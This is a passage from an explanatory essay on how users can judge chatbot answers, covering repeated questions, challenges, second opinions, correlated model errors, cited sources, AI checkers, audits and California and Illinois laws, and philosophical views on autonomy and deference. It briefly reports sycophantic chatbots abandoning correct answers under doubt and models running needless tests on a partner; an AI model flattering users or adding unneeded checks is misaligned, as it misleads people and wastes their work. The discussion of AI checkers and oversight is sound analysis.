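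Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. People on a graduate computing course had collected the answers by asking each question 50 times. On four-option science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Those consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time, hardly better than the 52% for all its science answers. Consistency was more informative for a smaller model that reasoned step by step, whose consistent answers were wrong 28% of the time, compared with 42% overall.

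The participants wrote their own prompts, but rewording didn't always help. On 28% of the science questions, the largest model was consistently wrong for everyone who tried the question, usually two or three people. Some of the consistency came from the order of the options, so changing the form of a question can reveal more than repeating it. The patient could ask which painkillers to avoid with the blood thinner, instead of asking again whether this one is safe. Starting a new conversation also helps, because otherwise the chatbot's input includes its earlier answer, which it may repeat.

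Users can sometimes find a contradiction within a single reply. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 adults in the United States eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional AI system called Theta answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong. One reply stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half.

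Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Some people evidently noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so other features of those questions may account for part of the difference. Checking explanations for contradictions may also become less useful as models improve, since contradictions became rarer when Wen and colleagues trained a model on people's approval.

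### "Are you sure?"

A user can also challenge an answer. Earlier studies cited by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that language models often change their answers when challenged. A change is evidence of a mistake only if the model is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 two-option questions and gets 800 right. When the user asks "are you sure?", it changes 40% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. That corrects 80 mistakes but introduces 160 new ones, so a user who always takes the final answer ends up with 720 right. A user who instead looks up the 240 changed answers in a reliable source ends up with 880 right. Of the answers the chatbot keeps, 84% are right, compared with 80% of its original answers, so its reassurance adds very little.

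Real chatbots may do better or worse than this. A sycophantic one may back down because the user sounds doubtful, whether or not it was right. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 never gave up a false position it had been instructed to defend. A user can't learn whether an answer is right by challenging a chatbot that always backs down or one that never does.

Before their main experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each participant answered three questions, then tried them again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or writing "I think you are wrong. Try again." In 44 of 47 cases, the participant's answer stayed the same. The other three answers went from wrong to right, two of them after ChatGPT corrected itself. But participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for feeling surer was that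 ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. The study is too small to measure how well follow-up questions work, but it shows that they can raise confidence without changing the answer.

### Asking another system

Suppose two systems are each right on 80% of two-option questions. How much their agreement is worth depends on how often they are wrong together. If each has an error rate of e, and both are wrong on a share j of the questions, then

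share right when they agree = (1 − 2e + j) ÷ (1 − 2e + 2j)

The top line is the share of questions on which both are right, and the bottom line adds those on which both are wrong.

| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| Half shared | 70% | 10% | 20% | 87.5% |
| All shared | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The more errors AI systems share, the more often they agree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that an answer is correct. If two systems never disagree, asking the second adds nothing, even though their agreement may make them look reliable. Goldman made the same point about a disciple who repeats whatever an expert says.

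When two AI systems disagree, one of them must be wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, checking for disagreement catches 80% of the first system's mistakes when their errors are independent, 50% when half are shared, and none when all are shared. If half are shared, a user who looks up every disagreement makes 200 checks per 1,000 questions and raises their accuracy from 80% to 90%.

Agreement between two systems is usually stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because two wrong answers can then differ. If two systems independently name the same obscure town, they probably didn't both guess it. The patient's question about whether a pill is safe has only two answers, so two systems that are both wrong will always agree.

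### How far models' errors overlap

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much errors overlap among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, recent models from three companies. The models chose the better of two replies in 400 pairs where a trusted label gave the right choice. They were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always coincide. The half-shared errors in the table correspond to a correlation of 0.375.

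Models from different companies shared about as many errors as different versions of Google's Gemini. The average correlation between errors among the study's six leading models was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within the Gemini family. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. The next table applies these averages to 1,000 answers from a system that is right 92% of the time, and so makes 80 mistakes.

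| Second opinion | Disagreements | Mistakes among them | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 147 | 74 | 99% |
| Equally accurate, correlation 0.56 | 65 | 32 | 95% |
| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 348 | 44 | 94% |

Asking a second leading model takes little effort, but it would flag only 32 of the 80 mistakes. If the two models agreed, the chance that the answer is right would rise from 92% to 95%. The weaker model would flag 44 mistakes, but the user would have to look up 348 answers to find them.

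Some of the apparent overlap may come from wrong labels, which can make several good models all seem to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation for a group of ten weaker judges. The problem could be larger for models that seldom err, because even a few wrong labels would make up a large share of their apparent mistakes.

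Other studies also find that models' errors overlap, but the size of the overlap depends on how researchers measure it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 older models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

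In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) report a smaller excess. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and used a scale where 0 is the agreement on wrong answers expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Averages ran from about 0.09 for pairs of models with the least similar writing to 0.17 for those with the most similar. But their measure of chance allows for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. This makes sense for studying what two particular models have in common, but it understates the user's problem, because the patient is misled just as badly when both chatbots make a mistake that nearly every model makes.

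A high correlation between models' errors can also exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. When something surprising happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so these shared errors don't necessarily come from shared flaws. Correlations also vary between models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between how far Claude and Gemini deviated from the expected responses on 62 tasks, while several other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another.

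Users can rarely look up the figure for two particular chatbots on a given subject, so a sensible default is to treat agreement between leading models as weak evidence that an answer is right, and disagreement as a good reason to look further.

### When two systems disagree

If two equally good systems disagree on a two-option question, each has a 50% chance of being right. The disagreement shows the user that the first answer is more doubtful than it seemed. Choosing the more confident or more detailed reply would bring back all the problems with those cues. If one system is known to be better on the subject, its answer is more likely to be right, though it deserves less confidence than it did before the disagreement.

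The user could also ask each system to criticise the other's answer. Researchers have proposed a formal version of this, called debate, to help judges who can't work out the answer themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each tries to expose flaws in the other's case. Debate should help if a false claim is easier to attack than to defend, and if the judge can follow the attack. In the patient's case, one chatbot might point out that the other's source is about people who don't take a blood thinner. The patient could confirm this by reading a sentence in the source.

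In the entrance exam study, students judged answers better after reading arguments for and against them. This gives debate modest support, but the study was too small to show that reading both sides was better than reading one. A live debate would let each side reply to the other, which could favour either the truth or the more skilful debater. Jones and colleagues found that advisers gained from arguing for the truth only when the listener was already fairly confident, so a judge who knows nothing about the subject may get little from a debate. Debate also can't expose a mistake that both systems share, since neither would raise it.

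### Looking for a source

A cited source can let the user check a claim outside the chatbot. The user has to establish that the source exists, that it supports the claim, and that it is right. The first two checks often require only careful reading. The user can quickly rule out a made-up reference or a real page about a different drug. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that Biswas and Lin mention, a United States court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions invented by an AI system. Anyone who had looked for those decisions could have discovered the problem without assessing the legal argument.

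Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran the experiment with Theta. They varied whether each answer came with an explanation, three links or both, and asked participants not to search the internet themselves. The d-primes here come from the paper's acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
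| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d-prime means that participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Sources on their own led participants to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while explanations led them to accept more of both. Even with sources, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

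Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When participants clicked, they accepted 81.7% of right answers and 63.0% of wrong ones, a d-prime (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 0.57. When they had links but didn't click, d-prime was about zero. The people who clicked may have been more careful in other ways, so the links may not explain all of the difference. Clicking also roughly doubled the time they spent on a question, from 1.08 minutes to 2.11.

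Links can affect people even if they don't open them. When answers came without an explanation, adding links raised participants' confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even when Theta was wrong. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, because the researchers had taken them from the search engine Perplexity and checked them. They often contradicted Theta's wrong answers, so anyone who clicked had a good chance of noticing the error. If a chatbot cited pages that repeated its mistake, clicking would not reveal the error, and the links might make it more convincing.

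### Answering first

A user can also answer a question themselves before reading the chatbot's answer, then compare the two. Suppose the user alone is right 60% of the time, the chatbot is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. On two-option questions, they agree 56% of the time, and their shared answer is then right 86% of the time. When they disagree, the chatbot is still right 73% of the time, so the user shouldn't normally override it. But over 1,000 questions, looking up the 440 disagreements would catch 120 of the chatbot's 200 mistakes.

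Users can check a chatbot's answer against their own only if they know something about the subject. They must also form their answer independently, which is harder after reading a persuasive explanation. Asking for the user's view before showing the chatbot's answer therefore probably achieves more than placing a reminder to "think carefully" below it.

Designers call features that make people think before accepting advice "cognitive forcing". Biswas and Lin cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that such features can reduce over-reliance, though they require extra effort. Users must make that effort on every question, including the many that the system would have answered correctly. The patient has no opinion about drug interactions, so it might be more useful to prompt them to consider what would happen if the answer were wrong, and whether a pharmacy is still open.

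### What users do in real conversations

In the largest study of how often people question a chatbot's answers without an experimenter asking them to, Biswas and Lin found that users visibly did so in 28.7% of their responses to checkable claims and recommendations. They collected 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's reply and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. A language model classified each response to a checkable claim or recommendation as checking ("What is your source?"), challenging ("the notice says Monday") or accepting (carrying on without either). The 28.7% includes both checking and challenging.

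Users had little to inspect, since 31.9% of replies invoked an outside authority but only 1.33% gave a web address. A reply that invoked an authority was hardly more likely than any other to include a link. The 31.9% figure is probably too high, because the researchers detected such language by matching phrases, and only about two-thirds of a small sample of matches were genuine. Correcting for this gives roughly 21%, still about 16 times the share with a web address. The saved records also leave out some sources that users may have seen on screen. In the records from Perplexity, about 40% of the replies that seemed to cite something had no source attached.

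Users questioned replies much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five exchanges about something checkable, users questioned at least 71% of the replies. Conversations with this much questioning made up 14.0% of those seeking technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those seeking help with writing. This may be because a failed computer command reveals a mistake at once, but the records can't separate that from differences in the users or the quality of the answers.

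Users often accepted the chatbot's reply after asking it to justify itself. After a message that Biswas and Lin classed as checking, users accepted the next reply 43.8% of the time, checked again 21.9% of the time and challenged it 17.4% of the time. In the remaining cases, their next message didn't address a checkable claim. We can't tell from these figures whether the users who accepted had received good evidence or only a more confident repetition of the claim.

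The records also cannot show whether users questioned correct replies or wrong ones, because nobody checked the chatbot's replies for accuracy. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies are wrong and users question 287. All of the following patterns would produce the same overall rate of 28.7%.

| Users' pattern | Wrong replies questioned | Right replies questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Question every wrong reply | 200 of 200 | 87 of 800 |
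| Question replies at random | 57 of 200 | 230 of 800 |
| Question only right replies | 0 of 200 | 287 of 800 |

Users could question few replies but choose them well, or question many indiscriminately. To measure how well they choose, researchers would have to mark a sample of replies as right or wrong and compare how often users questioned each kind. They would also need to know about checks made outside the chat, because the records count a reply as accepted if the user checks it elsewhere and returns with a new question.

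### Having an AI do the checking

Since most people rarely check AI answers, a company could have a second AI system check each one before the user sees it. The second system doesn't get tired, and it can catch the first system's chance errors. But if it judges each answer by comparing it with the one it would have given, it will approve mistakes it would also have made and reject correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

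Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the marking model, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of better ones. A cheap, less accurate model may therefore be a poor guide to a leading system's mistakes, because many of the answers it marks wrong will be correct.

Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

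effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation of errors)

The ten weaker judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth 1.4. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth less than 1.8. These figures measure how much independent information the panel's average contains, so they can't be converted directly into the accuracy of a majority vote. The vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than their individual average of about 92%.

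A second AI model is a more useful check when it uses evidence the first didn't have. It might look up a dose in a current drug database, run a program to see whether it works, or compare a claim with the page cited for it. The check then depends partly on that evidence, and less on whether the two models learned the same things.

Someone also has to decide when a check is worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether seven AI models could make this decision when working with an unreliable partner. In each of 324 invented scenarios, the models chose three times in a row whether to rely on the partner, test it, help it or take over. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. Most of the others tested too much. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was to skip an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 ran one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash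 26 times. More than half of all the unnecessary tests had no expected benefit even before their cost was subtracted, typically because no result would have changed the next decision.

The patient can likewise skip the second chatbot if they will ring the pharmacist whatever its answer. But the models in Chu and Huang's scenarios were given the rules for their partner's behaviour and told how bad each mistake would be. An AI system that checks medical advice would have to estimate both, and it may choose badly even if it chooses well when given this information.

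A user who relies on an AI checker no longer has to judge each answer, but has to trust the checker to catch the mistakes that matter. That trust requires evidence of how many of the first system's wrong answers the checker lets through and how many right ones it rejects. The checker's own accuracy isn't enough, because a checker that is right 92% of the time may still miss most of the other system's mistakes. If the checker reports that it consulted a drug database, the user also has to trust that it did so and read the entry correctly, unless it provides a link and the user opens it.

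## Vetting by outsiders

Most patients can't check a doctor's reasoning, but they can rely on checks by other people. A licensing board has examined the doctor and can discipline her or take away her licence. A patient she harms through negligence can sue her. Colleagues who can judge her work decide whether to refer patients to her, so she has a reputation to protect.

Some philosophers call the resulting attitude confidence rather than trust. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) explain in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that trust tends to involve beliefs about someone's motives and commitments, which a patient can hardly have about a doctor they have just met. Confidence requires only beliefs about the norms, certificates and laws that govern the doctor's work. People could have this confidence in a chatbot whether or not chatbots can have motives.

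### The expert as a model

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that people could rely on opaque AI, meaning AI whose workings they can't follow, much as they rely on experts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Laypeople often act reasonably when they defer to experts whose reasoning they don't understand.
2. This is reasonable mainly because institutions certify experts and expose those who fall short, for example by disbarring lawyers. It does not depend on faith in the expert's moral goodness.
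3. People want AI to be transparent mainly because transparency would help show whether it is trustworthy.
4. So if institutions could show this in another way, people could sometimes reasonably rely on AI that stays opaque.

Ross limits this conclusion. When a decision could do serious harm, people should first ask whether a transparent process would work equally well, and whether the likely benefits outweigh the damage a failure would do. A patient who can look up both drugs in a published table of interactions may not need the chatbot's opinion.

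Ross also grants that the institutions in the second step will be hard to reproduce. People trust medical boards because the boards' methods have worked for a long time, but AI certification has almost no history. Ross tentatively suggests measuring a model's history in epochs, or passes through its training data, instead of years. This seems a poor substitute, because extra epochs train the model further without showing the public whether a certifier's approvals turn out well. Ross also suggests looking for agreement among independently built models, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models share many of their errors.

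In late 2026, chatbots have few of the supports that doctors have. The nearest thing to a licence may be in Illinois, where the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate their most powerful models from January 2027. The statement covers matters such as the company's names, addresses and owners, so unlike a medical licence, it is not evidence of skill.

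A patient harmed by a chatbot's advice may be able to sue, but it can be unclear whom. One company may have built the model and another the app, a difficulty Manzini and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. The model's developer can't foresee every use of it, and the app's developer may be unable to see how the model works. Companies' concern for their reputations protects users least from mistakes that users never discover.

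### Three levels of evidence

Manzini and colleagues, who wrote the paper while working at Google and Google DeepMind, ask what evidence would justify relying on an AI assistant. They judge both the assistant and its developer on whether they are competent and whether their aims fit the user's. An assistant could be very good at booking holidays but still favour hotels that have paid for privileged access to its users. They propose gathering evidence at three levels.

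The first level is the assistant's design. Developers should test how people respond to the assistant, since most safety tests examine only the model. Calling an assistant an "expert", for example, might lead people to overrate it. In the patient's case, a useful test would have people with no medical training use the chatbot's answers to decide which painkiller to take.

Developers can't foresee everything people will ask, so the second level is their own practices. These include publishing principles, monitoring the assistant after release, and having it tested by staff who work independently of those building it. Manzini and colleagues also want developers to make claims precise enough for others to prove false. "Our assistant is safe" is too vague to disprove, unlike "our assistant gets at most 2% of these drug questions wrong."

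Companies sometimes mislead their customers, as Volkswagen did about its cars' emissions, and they may have good reasons to keep some safety information secret. The third level is therefore governance by outsiders, such as regulators, auditors and professional bodies. They can check whether a company's own monitoring is sound, hold the company to account and help users seek redress.

Manzini and colleagues accept that all this evidence is only a sign that an assistant deserves trust, and they leave open how much testing is enough. A developer could take some measures at every level without testing the assistant on the kind of question a particular user asks.

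### Benchmark scores as credentials

Companies often advertise their systems' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Users may treat these scores like exam results. But a score is an average, and a good average can hide poor results on one subject. If a chatbot scores 92% on a broad test, and a share w of the questions concerns one subject, the lowest possible accuracy on that subject is

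1 − 0.08/w

or zero if w is 8% or less. If half the questions are about medicine, the chatbot must have got at least 84% of them right. If only 2% are about drug interactions, it could have got every one of those wrong and still scored 92%.

Such an extreme case is unlikely, but a milder one could still lead the patient to choose the wrong chatbot. In this invented example, drug questions make up a tenth of the test.

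| Chatbot | Drug questions | Other questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 95% | 92% |
| Second | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The patient would do better with the second chatbot, although the first has the higher overall score. Publishing a score for each subject would solve this problem, but it would not show how well either chatbot advises a patient who forgets to mention their kidney disease.

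Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two tests of software repair, and found faults in both. Faults can distort a ranking. Suppose a test marks the correct answer as wrong on 10% of its questions. A system that answers 95% of the questions correctly will score 85.5%, and one that answers 90% correctly will score 81%, so the better system still ranks higher. But if the weaker system was trained on the faulty questions and memorised the answers marked as right, it will score 91% and rank first. A system that answered every question correctly would score only 90%, so a higher score is a reason for suspicion.

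Users could hardly have discovered such faults from a published ranking. Someone with the right expertise had to examine the test questions, and in this case it was a company whose own products the tests rank. Even after a test is discredited, its scores may keep circulating, whereas a doctor who loses her licence has to stop practising.

### What audits cover

In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on outside assessment of AI, CIO Dive reports. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The bill's references to accuracy concern the auditors' information and methods, not an AI system's answers. Auditors must disclose what they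 did not assess, but they give their reports to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish them.

The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), will let the state designate some auditors as having proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state must publish its criteria by January 2028, but no company has to hire a designated auditor. An earlier draft appears to have defined an audit as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for "safety, efficacy, reliability, or security", but the final text refers to internal controls.

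Lawmakers also reduced the legal benefit of passing. An early draft would have given the developer of a certified system a defence against injury claims, and a later draft would have required courts to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless someone showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but does not decide it. This is better for the patient, who might otherwise have found it harder to sue a certified developer over bad advice.

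Illinois is the first US state to require audits for the most advanced AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons such as biological ones, an AI system acting without oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or serious crime, or a system evading human control. Wrong advice about painkillers would not count, even if it harmed thousands of patients one at a time. Users cannot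 sue under the law, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

None of these three laws sets a standard for the accuracy of everyday advice. California's audits could cover accuracy only where another state law required it. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't give users an enforceable right to accurate answers. Manzini and colleagues note the common criticism that companies improve their reputations as soon as they sign voluntary commitments but often face few consequences for breaking them.

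### What a label can do

A user who reads that a chatbot is "independently audited" may assume that someone has checked its answers. Even a label awarded for accuracy could, like a track record, at most help users rely more on better chatbots.

Suppose users ask two chatbots 1,000 questions each. One chatbot is right 95% of the time and the other 80%. Without labels, users accept a random 70% of each chatbot's answers. If one chatbot has a label, they accept 90% of its answers and 50% of the other's. The table combines the results for both chatbots.

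| Label | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| On the better chatbot | 72% | 58% | 0.37 |
| On the worse chatbot | 68% | 82% | −0.44 |

For either chatbot alone, d-prime is zero in every row. An experiment that used only the labelled chatbot would therefore show only that the label made people accept more answers, right or wrong. An experiment that used both chatbots could show that the label improved discrimination, if the better chatbot carried it. Asking people whether they trust labelled systems more can't settle whether labels help, because a misleading label could raise trust just as much. The situation in the last row could arise if the company with the worse chatbot advertised a certificate for something else, such as its controls on catastrophic risk.

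Experiments on other kinds of reassurance suggest that a certificate could make people more willing to accept a chatbot's mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that links to sources could raise people's confidence even when the answer was wrong. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, people gave up a correct answer for an adviser's wrong one more often when they knew the adviser had a perfect record. Neither experiment used certificates, which may affect people less than a record they have seen for themselves. But a certificate for accuracy gives users much the same information as a good record, so it could also mislead them when a certified chatbot is wrong.

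### Vetting the vetters

In Goldman's view, a credential passes on the judgement of whoever awards it, so users also have to know which vetters to believe. Suppose half of all chatbots are good. A strict vetter approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, while a lax vetter approves 90% of both. Approval from the strict vetter raises the probability that a chatbot is good from 50% to 82%. If each company is randomly assigned one of the two vetters, and users don't know which, approval raises that probability only to 62%.

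If companies choose their own vetters, companies with bad chatbots have a reason to pick the lax one. Once they all do, vetters approve 90% of good chatbots and 90% of bad ones, so users can't use approval to distinguish good chatbots from bad ones unless they know which vetter gave it.

Under the Illinois Act, the developer hires its own auditor, and SB 813 lets auditors take payment from the companies they assess. Both laws prohibit payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

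California's registry will do little to help users identify strict auditors. Auditors write their own descriptions, and the state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The state can remove auditors who break the rules, but only after giving them a chance to contest the decision or correct the problem. At a hearing on the bill, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce objected that there were no objective standards for judging auditors' quality, according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings. The Chamber represents businesses, some of which might prefer to avoid audits, but the final law partly supports its objection. The law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

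Vetters may also need help from the companies they investigate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in which OpenAI's systems took part. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on the California State Senate's website, the investigation used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Anyone relying on METR's findings has to consider whether the credits influenced METR and whether the model shared weaknesses with the one under investigation, though this help doesn't show that the findings were wrong.

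Appointing someone to vet the vetters would raise the question of whether that person can be trusted. Ross suggests that people can stop asking this about doctors because the institutions that certify experts have a long history of success. Auditors of catastrophic risk will find it harder to build such a history, since many years may pass without a catastrophe even if the audits are poor.

Claims about accuracy are easier to check. If a vetter reports that a chatbot gets at most 2% of drug questions wrong, a university could mark its answers to 500 new questions of the same kind. If 25 were wrong, the claim would almost certainly be false, because a chatbot with a 2% error rate would make that many mistakes less than once in 10,000 such tests. The patient could not run this test, but other experts could repeat it, and the patient might hear about the result. The test is only possible if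 someone has published a specific claim about the chatbot's accuracy, and neither California's two laws nor the Illinois Act requires anyone to do so.

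## Whether such trust is self-governing

Suppose an outside body, such as a university, did test two chatbots on 500 questions about drug interactions and publish the results. One got 10 wrong, an error rate of 2%, and the other got 50 wrong. The patient with the sore knee reads the results, picks the better chatbot and follows its advice. Its wrong answers look just like its right ones, so the patient can't tell whether a particular reply is wrong. But the patient chose the chatbot for a good reason, and would switch if it did badly in a later test.

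This patient will usually be right about drug interactions, but philosophers disagree about whether the patient is still in charge of what they believe.

### Three levels of discrimination

The answers conflict partly because people can distinguish trustworthy from untrustworthy advice at three levels: between systems, between subjects and between single answers. Suppose users like the patient ask 1,000 questions, 900 about drug interactions and 100 about doses for children. The better chatbot is right on 98% of the questions about interactions but only 80% of those about children's doses, which the university didn't test. The rival is right 90% of the time on both.

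| What users can do | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Pick a chatbot at random and use it for everything | 931 on average |
| Pick the one that is better on interactions and use it for everything | 962 |
| Also take questions about children's doses to the rival | 972 |
| Also spot half of the remaining mistakes and look them up | 986 |

The patient can distinguish between systems, and between topics at least enough to notice that the test covered only interactions. But they can't tell which individual answers are wrong, so they will accept all 18 wrong answers about interactions.

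### Monitoring each answer

On the most demanding view, the patient's trust is blind because they would have believed a wrong answer just as readily as a right one. This view demands more than Fricker's requirement, which a listener can meet even when there are no signs of error to notice. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a similar demand by the philosophers Palermos and Pritchard, who think a person and an instrument can together count as a single knower only if the person is "in a position to be responsive were there something wrong".

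Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, connect this demand with self-governance. They argue that using a tool skilfully includes knowing when to stop and question it. For example, a radiologist can see when someone in an MRI scanner stops holding their breath, and pauses the scan because the image would be inaccurate. AI systems seldom give such warnings, so users have to rely on general claims about reliability, as the patient does. Buijsman and colleagues conclude that these users are less autonomous, because they can't tell when their decisions serve their own goals.

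Their main concern is with people such as doctors and drivers, who risk losing control over something they know how to do. The patient never had any skill with drug interactions. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* (2026) treats autonomy as graded and dependent on the user's competence. A nine-year-old using the writing aid Grammarly has minimal autonomy, while a professional editor using it keeps a high degree. By that standard, a pharmacist would have more autonomy than the patient when using the same chatbot.

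Andy Clark, whose reply Koskinen also reports, thinks that Palermos and Pritchard ask too much. People don't monitor their memory as it works, yet nobody concludes that they aren't in charge of what they remember. Clark does expect people to take care when they first adopt a tool, which the patient did by reading the test results. A further, practical objection is that when a system is wrong only 2% of the time and the user's only alternative is their own guess, even a fairly good ability to spot mistakes hardly improves the user's final answers. It is hard to see how lacking an ability that would change so little could make someone lose control of their beliefs.

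A defender of monitoring can reply that warnings would serve the patient better than guessing. With them, the patient would know which answers to take to the pharmacist and could avoid most of the 18 mistakes. This is a good reason for developers to build such warnings, as Buijsman and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't show that a patient who knows they have no warnings has given up control.

### Someone to answer for the system

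Koskinen has a different reason for calling reliance on AI blind. The argument is about science, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't fully check, often because they lack the expertise.
2. This is acceptable because their colleagues can take responsibility for their work, and because training, record-keeping and peer review keep the trust between them in check.
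3. Instruments fit this picture as long as someone understands them and takes responsibility for them. People who cross a bridge trust the engineers rather than the bridge.
4. Many AI systems work in ways too fast and complex for any human to follow, including their developers.
5. So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how these systems reach their results, and the systems can't take responsibility themselves.
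6. So scientists who rely on them do so blindly.

Koskinen illustrates the fourth step with a small printed patch that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. When they placed it in a scene, the classifiers labelled the whole picture a toaster, for reasons that were not entirely clear. A scientist would probably notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might miss a less absurd mistake.

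Reliance is "blind" here when no responsible person understands the system, however alert the user is. A patient who could spot half of the chatbot's mistakes would still be relying on it blindly. Koskinen concludes only that no existing theory of trust in science accounts for scientists' use of AI, not that they should stop using it. Koskinen sees no problem with scientists using AI to suggest a hypothesis that they then justify by other means.

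One reply is that the university's staff can take responsibility for the 2% figure without understanding how the chatbot works, and are to blame if they marked the answers carelessly. Koskinen answers a similar proposal by pointing out that testing a system doesn't make its workings any less opaque, and scientists still depend on those workings. Human minds are opaque too, but colleagues can examine the evidence for a scientist's claim without access to the scientist's private thoughts. A claim from an opaque AI system may have no separate justification to examine.

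That answer is weaker in the patient's case. A pharmacist can look up the two drugs and check the chatbot's advice without knowing anything about the chatbot. Koskinen's worry applies fully where an AI system finds a pattern that nobody can confirm any other way. Koskinen also holds science to a higher standard than everyday life, where people may believe an eyewitness they trust.

### Letting the advice replace one's own reasons

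The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that when people recognise an authority, they should let its judgement replace their own reasons for or against a belief, which philosophers call preemption. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends this view to AI in order to criticise it. On the definition Lange uses, an authority is in a much better position than the user on a particular subject, is able and prepared to help, and is correctly recognised by the user as such. Lange allows that an AI system might be an authority even if it has no beliefs.

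The main argument for preemption is that mixing one's own judgement with a better one gives worse results than relying on the better one alone. Suppose someone who knows a little pharmacology is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, while the chatbot is right on 98%. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 404 of 1,000 questions, and the chatbot is right on 392 of those. If the person always follows the chatbot, they get 980 right. If they instead keep their own answer in a random quarter of the disagreements, they correct 3 of the chatbot's mistakes but introduce 98 of their own, and get 885 right.

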